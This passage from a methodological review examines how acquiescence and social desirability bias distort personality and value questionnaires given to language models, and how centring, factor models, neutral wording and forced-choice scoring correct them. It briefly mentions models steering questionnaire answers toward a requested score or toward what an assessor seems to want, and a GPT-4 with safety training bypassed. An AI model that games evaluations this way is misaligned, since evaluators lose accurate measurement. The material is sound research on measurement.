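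The study's scoring method may favour a large first component. Standard scoring uses a fixed key, but Plisiecki and colleagues weighted each item by its loading on the first factor or component of the models' answers. The weights therefore reflect whatever separates the models most within a questionnaire, even if that is a tendency to agree with items.

The last row of the acquiescence table shows how much the weighting of answers can matter. Suppose two balanced ten-item questionnaires measure unrelated traits, and each item has a trait variance of 0.10, a bias variance of 0.60 and a noise variance of 0.30. Standard scoring cancels the bias, so the two scores have zero correlation. Weights taken from the first component add up the raw answers instead, which cancels the trait. The bias then contributes a variance of 60 to each score and the noise contributes 3, so the two scores correlate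 at 60 / 63, or 0.95. Repeating the analysis with the standard keys would show how much of the 47.1% depends on the weighting.

The same problem affects the component's correlation of 0.910 with the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire that Paulhus developed. The correlation is with the reweighted score, not the usual desirability score, so it is weaker evidence of social desirability bias than it appears.

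The study may understate the role of agreement for other reasons too. Keying was not among the six rated properties. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative links come from the BIS/BAS scales, whose published answer options run from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the analysis used those numbers without reversing them, a negative link means that models at the high end agreed more. In that case, 17 of the 20 strongest links run toward agreement, which would fit acquiescence well. Those items would also have the wrong sign in the analysis of the ratings, and correcting them could change its coefficients.

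Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the dimension comes from post-training, when developers teach models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They point out that models from the same developer differ widely, which makes a deliberate choice less likely. Comparing saved versions of an open model from different stages of training could test the idea.

### What a general factor in values would have to survive

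A general factor in models' values could be real, for instance if some models care more than others about honesty, fairness and users' welfare alike. To count as substantive, it would have to persist under changes that rule out or weaken each rival explanation.

The first check is balanced keying, because it takes the least work. The factor should remain when every value is measured with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items and scored in the standard way, and the two kinds of item should be related in the direction their content implies. This check rules out acquiescence as the source of the factor, but not social desirability.

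Controlling for desirability is harder because desirability scales are imperfect. In the example with five unrelated traits, subtracting a perfect measure of D would remove every correlation. With a desirability scale whose reliability is 0.70, the scores would still correlate at 0.17 and the first component would still explain 33% of the variance, so a false factor can remain after the correction. Desirability scales also pick up real virtues, so controlling for them can also remove part of a real factor. Neutral wording avoids some of this difficulty. *The properties and utility of less evaluative personality scales* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2020) found little support for higher-order factors in people once the items were neutral, and a factor in model values should also be tested with neutral items.

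The factor should also reappear with newly written items, since the wording of the original ones can introduce effects of both desirability and competence. Paraphrases that keep the original evaluative tone would be a weak test. Factors from the five-factor questionnaire that researchers have written specifically for models should also reappear with new items.

Testing whether the component appears in a different sample of respondents means fixing its weights in one group of models and applying them to another, preferably from other developers. Plisiecki and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their model scores by resampling the questionnaires but kept the same 50 models, so their intervals do not show whether the component would appear in a new group. Testing thousands of personas from a single model would not show this either.

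Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, met some of these requirements by avoiding rating scales. They used language models to identify values in free text from 33 models, each given 21 prompts that steered it toward particular values. The analysis yielded five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Without a rating scale, a model can't favor high or low numbers, but it can still write what people approve of, and the steering prompts created part of the variation.

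They also tested whether the factors fitted new measurements and could predict which of two models was safer. The second test comes closer to the evidence needed to show that a factor is substantive, but the values came from the models' answers to prompts from the same benchmark that supplied the safety scores. Prediction would be more convincing if the values and the behaviour were measured on separate tasks.

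Even then, the choice of behaviour matters. The ideal-employee factor was related to performance partly because some applicants were better at working out what the selectors wanted. A model with that skill could describe itself favourably on a questionnaire and behave well in any test it recognised. A factor found in models' answers would therefore have to predict conduct in ordinary use, where the approved action is not obvious, and predict it better than scores for the separate values do.

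## Corrections through wording, scoring and desirability scales

Balanced keying keeps acquiescence out of a total score but leaves it in the correlations between items, where it can produce false factors. Psychologists can remove it there too, by adjusting the answers or adding a factor for it. Social desirability bias is harder to correct because it moves answers in the same direction as the trait does. Researchers try to reduce it by changing the wording, measuring the bias with a separate scale, or changing the conditions under which people answer.

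### Subtracting each respondent's lean

Within-respondent centring estimates how far a respondent leans toward one end of the scale and subtracts that amount from every answer. The researcher picks pairs of items with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and averages the answers to all of them before flipping any. On a 5-point scale, someone who responds only to the content should average about 3, because agreeing with one item in a pair means disagreeing with the other. If the average is a and the midpoint is m, the corrected answer is

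x′ = x − (a − m)

Suppose a model answers 4, 5, 4 and 4 to four forward-keyed extraversion items, and 4 and 3 to two reverse-keyed ones. The first two forward-keyed items are opposites of the reverse-keyed ones, so the mean answer across these two pairs is a = (4 + 5 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 4, one point above the midpoint. Subtracting 1 from every answer gives 3, 4, 3 and 3 for the forward-keyed items, and 3 and 2 for the reverse-keyed ones. After reverse-scoring the last two, the extraversion score is 3.33, compared with 3.67 without the correction.

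On a balanced questionnaire, centring leaves the total score unchanged but changes the correlations between items. Take ten items, half of them reverse-keyed, with a trait variance of 0.10, a bias variance of 0.60 and a noise variance of 0.30, as in the most biased case in the previous section. Before centring, Cronbach's alpha is only 0.26, even though the bias cancels in the total and the total's true reliability is 10 / 13, or 0.77. If centring removed the bias completely, every pair of items would correlate at 0.25 and alpha would rise to 0.77. The near-zero alphas that Meyer and colleagues found on balanced instruments may therefore understate how reliable the total scores are.

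Real corrections are less exact, because the average a contains noise. In this example, calculating a from the same ten items would give correlations of 0.19 between items with the same keying and 0.35 between items with opposite keying. Calculating a from a separate set of item pairs avoids this distortion.

The *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a questionnaire for Brazilian school students, shows the effect of the correction on human data. The students' average for a was 2.95, close to the expected 3, but the standard deviation was 0.37. In the uncorrected answers, one of the intended skill domains did not appear as a factor, and one factor mainly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

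Centring assumes that the paired items are true opposites, that the lean is the same for every item, and that it adds to a respondent's reaction to the content instead of replacing it. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (Nieto, Garrido and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the last assumption fails. Two people answering ten balanced items on a 4-point scale have accurate totals of 14 and 36. If both switch to agreeing wherever they would have disagreed, their totals become 24 and 26. Centring can't restore the original difference, because the answers no longer contain it.

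That assumption fails for the five models in Meyer and colleagues' sample that gave the same number for all 300 items. Researchers should report such models separately, because centring gives them all a meaningless score of 3. For the other models, Meyer and colleagues' estimates of trait and bias amount to the same correction. These estimates show that the lean can be measured in models, but nobody has checked the corrected trait scores against an outside standard.

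### A factor for the lean

Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman proposed the other method in *Random intercept item factor analysis* (2006). Ordinary factor analysis gives each item one baseline for all respondents. The random-intercept model lets the baseline vary from one respondent to the next:

y = μ + ζ + λf + e

Here μ (mu) is the item's average, ζ (zeta) the respondent's lean, f the trait, λ the item's loading on the trait and e the noise. The researcher adds a factor with a loading of 1 on every item, does not flip the reverse-keyed answers, and assumes that the new factor is uncorrelated with the trait. This adds only one quantity to estimate, the variance of the lean, ω (omega).

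If every item loads equally strongly on the trait, the covariance before flipping is ω + λ² for two items with the same keying and ω − λ² for two with opposite keying. In the ten-item example, these covariances are 0.70 and 0.50. Half their sum gives the bias variance, ω = 0.60, and half their difference gives the trait variance, λ² = 0.10, matching the values we started with. If all the items were forward-keyed, we would have only the covariance of 0.70 and could not separate bias variance from trait variance. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* therefore restricts the method to questionnaires with reverse-keyed items.

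A simulation study, *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias*, compared this approach with a form of centring and with an exploratory factor analysis. The equal-loading factor performed best overall, even when the true loadings were unequal. Ignoring acquiescence did little harm when it was weak, but that gives little reason to ignore it in comparisons between language models, where the bias variance is several times the trait variance.

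The method is better for studying the structure of a questionnaire than for scoring respondents. Nieto and colleagues simulated acquiescence, careless reading and difficulty with reverse-worded items. Adding the factor always made the model fit the data well, but the estimated trait scores were no more accurate than those from a model without it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a language model's corrected score is accurate.

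Equal loadings are plausible within one questionnaire that uses the same scale throughout, but much less plausible across a whole battery. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within an inventory and less stable between questionnaires and tasks. The average bias was also larger on risk instruments (0.51) than on personality instruments (0.30).

Suppose that models' bias has a variance of 0.60 on each of two questionnaires, but that the two biases correlate at only 0.5. Items from the same questionnaire then share a bias covariance of 0.60, while items from different questionnaires share 0.30. A single bias factor that accounts for the 0.30 leaves another 0.30 unexplained within each questionnaire, which an analyst could mistake for a trait. Giving each questionnaire its own bias factor, and letting these factors correlate, would solve the problem in principle but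 would require more data than 56 models provide. Estimation can fail even for one questionnaire, as it did when Sühr and colleagues added an acquiescence factor to their analysis of language models' answers.

As an easier option, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response labels on half the items, so that 5 sometimes means "very inaccurate". Nobody has tested this. A model that tends to choose high numbers would agree with half the items and disagree with the others. The reversal would separate a tendency to choose certain numbers from the trait without any new items. But a model that tends to agree with statements would choose "accurate" whichever number it was paired with, so reverse-keyed items would still be necessary.

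### Neutral wording

Evaluatively neutral rewording tries to remove the reason for a desirable answer. We can add it to the earlier formula by giving each item its own sensitivity to approval, w:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + wD + ε

Rewording aims to make answers to an item depend very little on the respondent's tendency to give approved answers, without weakening the item's connection to the trait being measured. For example, a test designer might replace "I am patient with people" with "I let people take as long as they like", which describes similar behaviour in less approving terms.

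Studies by Bäckström and colleagues support this approach in people, since neutral items greatly reduced the general factor and still predicted behaviour. Wood, Anglim and Horwood (2022) took a similar approach to develop a less evaluative Big Five questionnaire. The method requires describing a trait without praise or blame, which is easier for extraversion than for honesty or cruelty.

Rewriting an item for models also risks changing what it measures. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire developed for language models, with one scale covering warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Paraphrased items still loaded on this scale when they described experiences, but not when they used more mechanical phrases such as "I process". A designer who removes feelings from items to make them less flattering could therefore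 also remove the trait they were meant to measure.

Researchers also need to check that the new items are neutral. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate 100 IPIP items from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), in blocks of 25, and averaged the ratings. The same procedure could screen the new items, since neutral ones should score near 5. But the models rated how desirable each item is in an adult, and the norms for a chatbot may differ. For example, many people would find ambition alarming in an AI system, although it is often admirable in a person.

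No study appears to have given language models both one of these neutral Big Five questionnaires and its ordinary version. Song and colleagues used items rewritten to hide the subject of the question, and these had no consistent effect on the Big Five.

### Changing the question in simulated surveys

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* is the most direct test of wording changes on models. "Silicon sampling" means using a language model to simulate survey respondents. The study gave three models 5,441 profiles, each with eight attributes such as age, race and party, and asked ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. It compared the simulated answers with those of real respondents.

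Five annotators agreed on the most socially approved answer to nine of the ten questions, but not on whether the question about the economy had one. For the other nine, the desirability gap is how much more the simulated sample leans toward the approved answer than the real sample does. If 65% of simulated respondents and 40% of real ones choose it, the gap is +0.25. On questions with ordered answers, the gap compares mean positions on the scale instead. The study also measured the overall mismatch between the two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

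All three models leaned toward approved answers on average, with mean gaps of +0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and +0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini. The study then tried four changes:

- Reformulation asked how "this respondent" would answer, and made the wording of four questions more neutral.
- Reverse-coding turned the question around, for example by asking about agreement that climate change is unrelated to severe weather.
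- Priming told the model to value logic, objectivity and evidence.
- A preamble asked for sincerity and promised that nobody would judge the answers.

Another test used only the third-person phrasing. The table gives the change in the average size of the gap, then the change in divergence. Negative numbers are improvements, and † marks changes whose 95% interval across questions excludes zero.

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
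|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.314 / 0.172 | 0.178 / 0.141 | 0.198 / 0.078 |
| Reformulation | −0.065† / −0.026 | +0.043 / +0.005 | −0.050 / −0.019 |
| Third person alone | −0.064† / −0.039† | +0.029 / +0.028 | −0.043† / −0.017 |
| Reverse-coding (six questions) | +0.012 / +0.026 | +0.157 / +0.121 | +0.114 / +0.146 |
| Priming | −0.051 / +0.009 | −0.018 / +0.015 | +0.042† / +0.042† |
| Preamble | −0.043 / −0.003 | +0.020 / +0.007 | +0.065† / +0.043† |

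Third-person phrasing was the most reliable correction, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. It did not help Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers were already polarised. On gay marriage, for instance, the model chose the socially approved answer less often than real respondents did, so it had no desirability bias to remove.

Reverse-coding failed partly because some questions have no exact opposite. The original question on gender roles described a man who works while a woman looks after the home. The reversed version described a couple who share the work and the home, which is a different arrangement rather than a simple negation. The preamble increased GPT-4.1 mini's gap by about a third.

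Reformulation improved results only for certain questions. With GPT-4.1 mini, both measures improved on the same four of eight questions in the 2020 and 2024 surveys. Of ten World Values Survey questions tested, only two showed less desirability bias on both measures in all three countries (the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain).

On every question with an approved answer, left-leaning respondents gave answers closer to it than right-leaning ones did, so a smaller gap could mean only that the simulated sample had moved to the right. The question on drug addiction is a better test because it divides left and right much less. Reformulation reduced GPT-4.1 mini's gap on that question from 0.30 to 0.24, which suggests that a shift to the right does not fully explain the improvement.

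It is unclear why third-person phrasing works. It may make the question seem less like an evaluation of the model, reduce the model's tendency to agree with the user, or turn role-play into a prediction about someone else. The last possibility would be a serious problem if the aim is to measure the model itself. In Plisiecki and colleagues' study, the quarter of models least willing to report distress and flaws had an average endorsement of 0.19 out of 1 on distress items when answering as themselves, and 0.47 when simulating a person. Asking about "this respondent" would probably produce the higher figure, which describes the model's idea of people.

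### Scales that measure desirable responding

Researchers can also measure desirable responding separately and use the result to flag or adjust other scores. The best-known instruments are the Crowne–Marlowe scale and Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR), which has separate scales for impression management and self-deception. One approach sets aside respondents above a cut-off. The other adjusts each trait score:

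adjusted score = score − β(S − S̄)

S is the respondent's desirability score, S̄ is the average desirability score, and β is how much the trait score typically rises with each point of S. If β is 0.05 and a respondent's desirability score is 25 where the average is 15, the adjustment lowers the trait score by 0.5 points.

The adjustment assumes that a high S reflects exaggeration. The classic evidence against this comes from McCrae and Costa (1983), who compared people's self-reports with their spouses' ratings. Correcting the self-reports did not generally bring them closer to the spouses' ratings, and often moved them further away. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), who called social desirability a "red herring", reached a similar conclusion about hiring in a meta-analysis. Desirability scores were related to emotional stability and conscientiousness, and controlling for them left the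 link between personality scores and job performance intact. Li and Bagger (2006) found much the same in a meta-analysis of the BIDR.

A more recent meta-analysis, by Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2022), looked at economic games in which generosity costs money. The correlation between desirability scores and generosity was close to zero. This counts against the view that high scorers are simply better people, but it does not show that the scales measure exaggeration. Lanz and colleagues recommend not using the scales.

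Correlations with job performance are a poor test for desirability bias. Paunonen and LeBel (2012) added large amounts of this bias to simulated scores and found that the correlation with an outcome fell only slightly, even though some individuals' scores were badly wrong. Impression management scores also rise when answers are public, so the scales do measure something about the situation. This evidence supports the existence of the bias more than it supports subtracting the desirability score S.

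The case for adjustment is weaker still for language models. The scales and their scoring keys are public, and Han and colleagues found that models can usually choose the answer that produces a requested score. Many items also describe human lives, so Malberg and colleagues dropped about half the Crowne–Marlowe items. The shortened scale has no established human average or cut-off. If β comes from human data, the adjustment also assumes that desirability and the trait are related in models as they are in people.

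A more basic problem is that Crowne and Marlowe chose virtues that hardly any person has. One item reads "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". A chatbot that concedes every correction, including mistaken ones, could truthfully agree. A high score would then accurately describe unusual behaviour, so subtracting it would make the profile less accurate.

Early studies with these scales are mostly of historical interest. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to pretend it was not an AI, then gave it the BIDR several times in June and July 2023. Compared with men's averages, it scored high on impression management and low on self-deception. But its BIDR scores did not track its Big Five scores. Its Big Five profile was most favourable on a day when impression management was not especially high, and more moderate on the day when impression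 management peaked. Adjusting for the BIDR scores would have corrected the most flattering profile less than the more moderate one.

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, used related scales on seven models and found mostly desirable profiles, in claims of both competence and warmth. They also describe an earlier study in which nearly all models scored higher than people on a desirability scale, while a version of GPT-4 with its safety training bypassed gave less desirable answers. This suggests that training affects scores on these scales, but it doesn't show that the scales can tell whether training has given a model good traits or led it to exaggerate them.

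Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that models show desirable responding "by proxy", meaning that the people who prepare the training data manage the impression the model gives. They measure a model's reluctance to claim distress and flaws by comparing its answers as itself with its answers as a simulated person. An advantage of this method is that it does not need questions about impossible virtues. However, a large difference does not prove bias, because a chatbot may be right both to deny having panic attacks and to say that people have them.

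### Conditions of administration

Giving each item in a fresh context prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones and hides the rest of the questionnaire. This matters for some models, since GPT-4's scores shifted by more than a human standard deviation when Salecha and colleagues presented items in batches. Fresh contexts do not remove a profile that training has built into every answer. Plisiecki and colleagues used a fresh context for every item when they compared 67 base models with their tuned versions. The tuned version scored higher for warmth, absorption and meaning in 62 of the pairs, and the average increase across all 67 was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Meyer and colleagues' results show that fresh contexts also leave directional response bias in place.

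New paraphrases reduce the influence of memorised wording. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 41 models three versions of their questionnaire. One used mostly published items, one paraphrased those items, and one used new items about the same topics. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 on average across versions, compared with 0.27 for different scales. Results for single items were much less stable. One item-level statistic compares how much models differ when answering as themselves with how much they differ when simulating a person. It correlated with its original values at 0.54 for the original wording, 0.39 for the paraphrases and 0.11 for the new items. Researchers should therefore draw conclusions from whole scales, preferably using several versions.

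A paraphrased item usually has the same approved answer as the original, so agreement between the two is not evidence against social desirability bias. In the batch-size experiment, GPT-4's shift was about as large with paraphrased items as with the originals.

Promises of privacy work on people by changing what they expect to happen. Psychologists have also used the "bogus pipeline", in which they tell respondents that a machine can detect lies. In another method, randomised response, a private coin toss or similar device hides which question the respondent is answering. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* points out that a model can receive all of these only as text in the prompt. It has no private randomising device unless the researcher builds one. Malberg and colleagues found almost no difference between GPT-4o's confidential and public answers, and the preamble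 in the survey study made GPT-4.1 mini's answers more desirable.

The table separates the methods that researchers have tested on models from those whose transfer from human psychology is only plausible.

| Method | Bias addressed | Evidence on models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-respondent centring | Directional response bias | Equivalent estimates for 56 models by Meyer and colleagues | Tested as a measure of bias; better trait scores are only plausible |
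| Random-intercept factor analysis | Directional response bias in correlations | An acquiescence factor failed to converge for Sühr and colleagues | Plausible within one questionnaire, with enough respondents |
| Reversed labels on half the items | Preference for high or low numbers | None | Plausible and cheap to test |
| Neutral rewording | Social desirability bias | No direct comparison on the Big Five | Plausible, with good human evidence |
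| Third-person phrasing | Social desirability bias in simulated people | Gap about a fifth smaller in two of three models | Tested, with a partial benefit; unsuitable for a model's self-description |
| Reverse-coded survey questions | Social desirability bias | Larger average gap in all three models, with wide uncertainty | Tested and unreliable |
| Requests for logic or sincerity | Social desirability bias | Larger gap in GPT-4.1 mini, no dependable change in two Llama models | Tested; no dependable benefit |
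| Desirability scales | Social desirability bias | High scores, but no evidence that adjustment improves accuracy | Not recommended |
| One item per fresh context | Influence of earlier answers and of seeing the whole test | Prevents the batch shift, but tuned profiles and directional bias remain | Tested, with a partial benefit |
| New paraphrases | Memorised or unusual wording | Scales agree across versions, but GPT-4's desirability shift remained | Tested for wording effects; does not remove desirability |
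| Promises of privacy | Impression management | Almost no effect in GPT-4o | Tested, with little or no benefit |

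## Forced choice between equally desirable statements

In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent sees two or more statements together and picks the one that fits best, rather than rating each statement alone. If people consider the statements equally desirable, picking one over another doesn't make the respondent look better.

Take "Respect others", which measures agreeableness, and "Remain calm under pressure", which measures emotional stability (the approved end of neuroticism). We can write the appeal of each statement as a self-description as

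u = c + λθ + wD + ε

Here θ is the respondent's level on the trait and λ the statement's loading on it. As before, D is the respondent's tendency toward approved answers, w the statement's sensitivity to that tendency and ε the noise. The constant c allows for statements that people endorse more readily in general. The respondent picks the statement with the greater appeal, so the answer depends only on the difference:

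u₁ − u₂ = (c₁ − c₂) + (λ₁θ₁ − λ₂θ₂) + (w₁ − w₂)D + (ε₁ − ε₂)

If both statements are equally sensitive to approval, w₁ − w₂ is zero and D drops out. A habit of agreeing drops out too, because it adds the same amount to both appeals. Here is what happens to an invented respondent who slightly prefers the calm statement:

| Push toward approval | Appeal of "Respect others" | Appeal of "Remain calm" | Choice |
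|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.6 | Calm, by 0.6 |
| 1.5 on both | 4.5 | 5.1 | Calm, by 0.6 |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | Calm, by 0.3 |
| 1.5 and 0.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 | Respect, by 0.3 |

On a rating scale, both answers would have risen in every row with pressure to give desirable answers. In the forced choice, a small mismatch in desirability between the statements weakens the respondent's preference, and a large one reverses it. Preferences reverse most easily in respondents who were initially almost indifferent.

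### Why counting choices fails

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, explain the problem with the obvious scoring method, which gives a trait one point each time the respondent picks its statement. Every respondent gives out the same number of points, so the trait scores always add up to the same total. Psychologists call such scores "ipsative".

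Suppose a questionnaire compares each of the Big Five with each of the others three times, which makes 30 pairs. Two respondents always pick the statement for their stronger trait:

| Trait | First respondent's level | Points | Second respondent's level | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.8 | 12 | 2.8 | 12 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.6 | 9 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Emotional stability | 4.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 6 |
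| Openness | 4.2 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Extraversion | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The first respondent is two points higher on every trait, but both respondents get the same scores. The first respondent's extraversion of 4.0 gets zero points, while the second's agreeableness of 2.8 gets the maximum. The points correctly rank the traits within each respondent but can't be used to compare the two respondents.

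Counting also distorts correlations. A total that never changes has a variance of zero. If k trait scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at r on average, the variance of their total is k + k(k − 1)r, and setting this to zero gives

r = −1 / (k − 1)

When forced choices are scored by counting, the average correlation between five trait scores has to be −0.25, whatever the true correlations are. Counting therefore makes unrelated traits look negatively correlated, whereas a shared desirability bias makes them look like one general virtue, as an earlier section showed. With 30 traits the average would be only −0.03, which is why counting works acceptably in some long workplace questionnaires. The scores' covariances with any outside measure must also add up to zero, so if agreeableness goes with helpful behaviour, some other trait will appear to go with unhelpful behaviour.

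Real questionnaires often relax the constraint, for instance by mixing positive and negative statements. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples of people who took matched forced-choice and rating measures, found that traits correlated less with each other under forced choice, though how much less varied considerably.

### Modelling the comparison itself

Item response theory offers a way out. It estimates a respondent's trait level from the probability of each answer, and it can use a formula designed for comparisons. The formula goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people compare two objects by the psychological value each has for them and choose the higher. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, in *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires*, built a scoring method on this idea, called Thurstonian item response theory. The probability of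 choosing statement 1 over statement 2 is

P = Φ[(λ₁θ₁ − λ₂θ₂ − γ) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²)]

where γ (gamma) allows for one statement being more popular in general, ψ₁² and ψ₂² are the noise variances of the two appeals, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The computer estimates the loadings and thresholds from many respondents' choices, then finds the trait levels that best explain each respondent's answers.

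Because the method estimates levels instead of handing out points, the scores no longer have to add up to a constant. How much the answers say about level depends on the loadings. In the table below, γ is zero, the two noise variances add up to 1, and the respondent has trait levels of 1 and 0.5:

| Loadings of the two statements | Chance of choosing the first | Chance if both traits are one unit higher |
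|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 77% | 89% |
| 1 and −1 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

With equal loadings, raising both traits by the same amount doesn't change the answers, so no scoring method can detect the increase. A pair with loadings of opposite sign is very informative because the answer depends on the sum of the traits. But such a pair usually sets a flattering statement against an unflattering one, such as "Respect others" against "Get stressed out easily", and anyone who wants to look good can see which to pick.

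### Matched pairs for nine models

In February 2026, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji applied the full method to language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They started with the 100 IPIP items that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had each rated 30 times for desirability on a nine-point scale, and dropped two about voting. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. As a check against human opinion, both models also rated 100 trait adjectives for which human norms exist. Each model's ratings correlated with those norms at 0.95.

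An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs, each pairing statements about two different traits. It first minimised the largest gap in desirability within any pair, then the overall gap. Each trait had to appear in 12 pairs, and each combination of two traits in three. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 points and the average gap was 0.03. Some pairs are flattering, like "Accept people as they are" with "Enjoy hearing new ideas" (both 8.75). Others are unflattering, like "Worry about things" (2.70) with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" (2.63).

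The nine models were three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people, whose levels on the five traits the researchers had drawn at random, with correlations between traits like those found in humans. The prompt described each persona with adjectives, strengthened or weakened by words such as "extremely" or "a bit". The models rated all 60 statements separately on a 7-point scale. They also compared the statements in each of the 30 pairs on another 7-point scale, from the left one being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate.

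Every persona answered under two instructions. One asked it to be as honest as possible, and the other to present itself "in the best possible light". Okada and colleagues estimated trait levels with item response theory in both formats and measured the effect of the second instruction as

d = (mean of fake-good score − honest score) / (standard deviation of that difference across personas)

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive d always means a shift toward more socially desirable answers. If scores rise by 0.8 on average and the rises have a standard deviation of 0.4, d is 2. An average rise of only 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 also gives a d of 2, so d depends on how uniform the shift is as well as how large. It therefore isn't comparable with GPT-4's shift of 1.20 in the batch-size experiment, which was scaled by the spread of scores among people.

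When the models gave ratings, all 45 shifts (nine models on five traits) were large and in the socially desirable direction. The shifts were much smaller, and often close to zero, when the models chose between matched statements. For most models, d fell from well above 0.5, a level Okada and colleagues recommend avoiding, to the range they consider negligible or moderate. It fell most in the models that had shifted most on the ratings, but some models still shifted noticeably.

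A questionnaire that produced random scores would also show no faking, so Okada and colleagues checked how well the honest scores correlated with the traits they had assigned. Most correlations for the pairs were 0.50 or higher, which they count as acceptable, and some exceeded 0.70, which they count as strong, though ratings often had higher correlations than the pairs.

Part of this loss may come from having less data, since the models gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Each trait appeared in 12 answers in either format, but each comparison had to provide information about two traits. Asking for 60 comparisons would show how much of the loss comes from the format itself.

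### How far the result reaches

The fake-good instruction told the models to make a good impression. As the experiments with job and court settings showed, models may respond differently when a prompt only hints at what the assessor wants. In people, instructed faking probably exaggerates the problem, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) found more faking in experiments than in real selection. No study appears to have repeated the batch-size experiment with matched pairs, which would show whether matched pairs also reduce the shift that occurs without an instruction to fake.

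The respondents were also personas, not the models' default assistants. A persona described as extremely sociable and rather careless has clear preferences between the statements, but an assistant that training has made kind, diligent and calm may have very few and could answer "about the same" to most pairs. Scoring the assistant would also be difficult, because the statistical model's loadings were estimated from up to 900 questionnaires, all completed by personas, and may not hold for an assistant answering as itself.

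The desirability scale has a ceiling that could hide differences in how strongly people approve of two statements. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both averaged 9.00, the top of the scale, so all 60 ratings were 9. An assessor may also want something more specific than general desirability. "Do things according to a plan" and "Have a vivid imagination" both scored 7.93, but an applicant for an accounting job would know to choose the first. A model that infers what its assessor wants could do the same, even with pairs that are perfectly matched for general desirability.

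### Priorities without levels

The published list of pairs shows a more basic limitation. The optimisation program required at least 40% of the pairs to combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one, because such pairs give the most information about a respondent's trait levels. Twelve of the 30 pairs are of this kind, and all twelve involve neuroticism. "Remain calm under pressure" counts as reverse-keyed only because the trait is named after its undesirable end. If we rename the trait emotional stability, the two statements in every pair are keyed in the same direction.

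A shift toward the approved end on all five traits therefore nearly disappears from the answers. Suppose two statements have loadings of 1.2 and 1.0, and a respondent moves one unit toward the approved end on both traits. The signal behind a rating of the first statement rises by 1.2, but the signal behind a choice between the two changes by only (1.2 − 1.0) / √2, or 0.14. The √2 is part of the scaling that Okada and colleagues use. This cancellation is how the format resists faking, but it also occurs when the respondent really is better on every trait.

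The recovery test doesn't rule this out. The personas' assigned traits correlated at about 0.31 on average once all five pointed in the approved direction. Imagine a perfect measure of priorities that knows exactly how far each trait lies above or below a persona's own average, and nothing at all about that average. If we treat all the correlations as equal, its scores would still correlate with the assigned traits at

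√((1 − 1/5) × (1 − 0.31)) = 0.74

That would count as strong recovery by the study's own standard. A sharper test would be to average each persona's five assigned traits, all scored so that higher is more socially desirable, and correlate that average with the average of the five estimates. A low correlation would mean that the forced-choice pairs had failed to capture how desirable each persona's traits were overall. The data are public, so this would not need a new experiment.

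Forced choice seriously limits comparisons between assistants. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is kinder and more diligent than the old one. If the old model is at 3.5 on both traits and the new one is at 4.5 on both, they will give nearly the same answers to matched pairs. The pairs could still show that one model puts kindness before diligence and the other does the reverse. If every leading model really is high on all the approved traits, these priorities may be the more interesting difference, but they don't show whether the high ratings were accurate.

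### What happens with people

Evidence from human respondents supports forced choice as a defence against faking, but how well it works depends on the questionnaire and the trait. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), a meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow, compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes settings and found an overall inflation of only 0.06 when the stakes were high. Scores were inflated less when the statements were balanced in desirability and when the scoring allowed comparisons between people. Traits that mattered for the job were inflated more than traits that didn't, as we would expect if applicants tried to match what the employer wanted rather than just look good in general.

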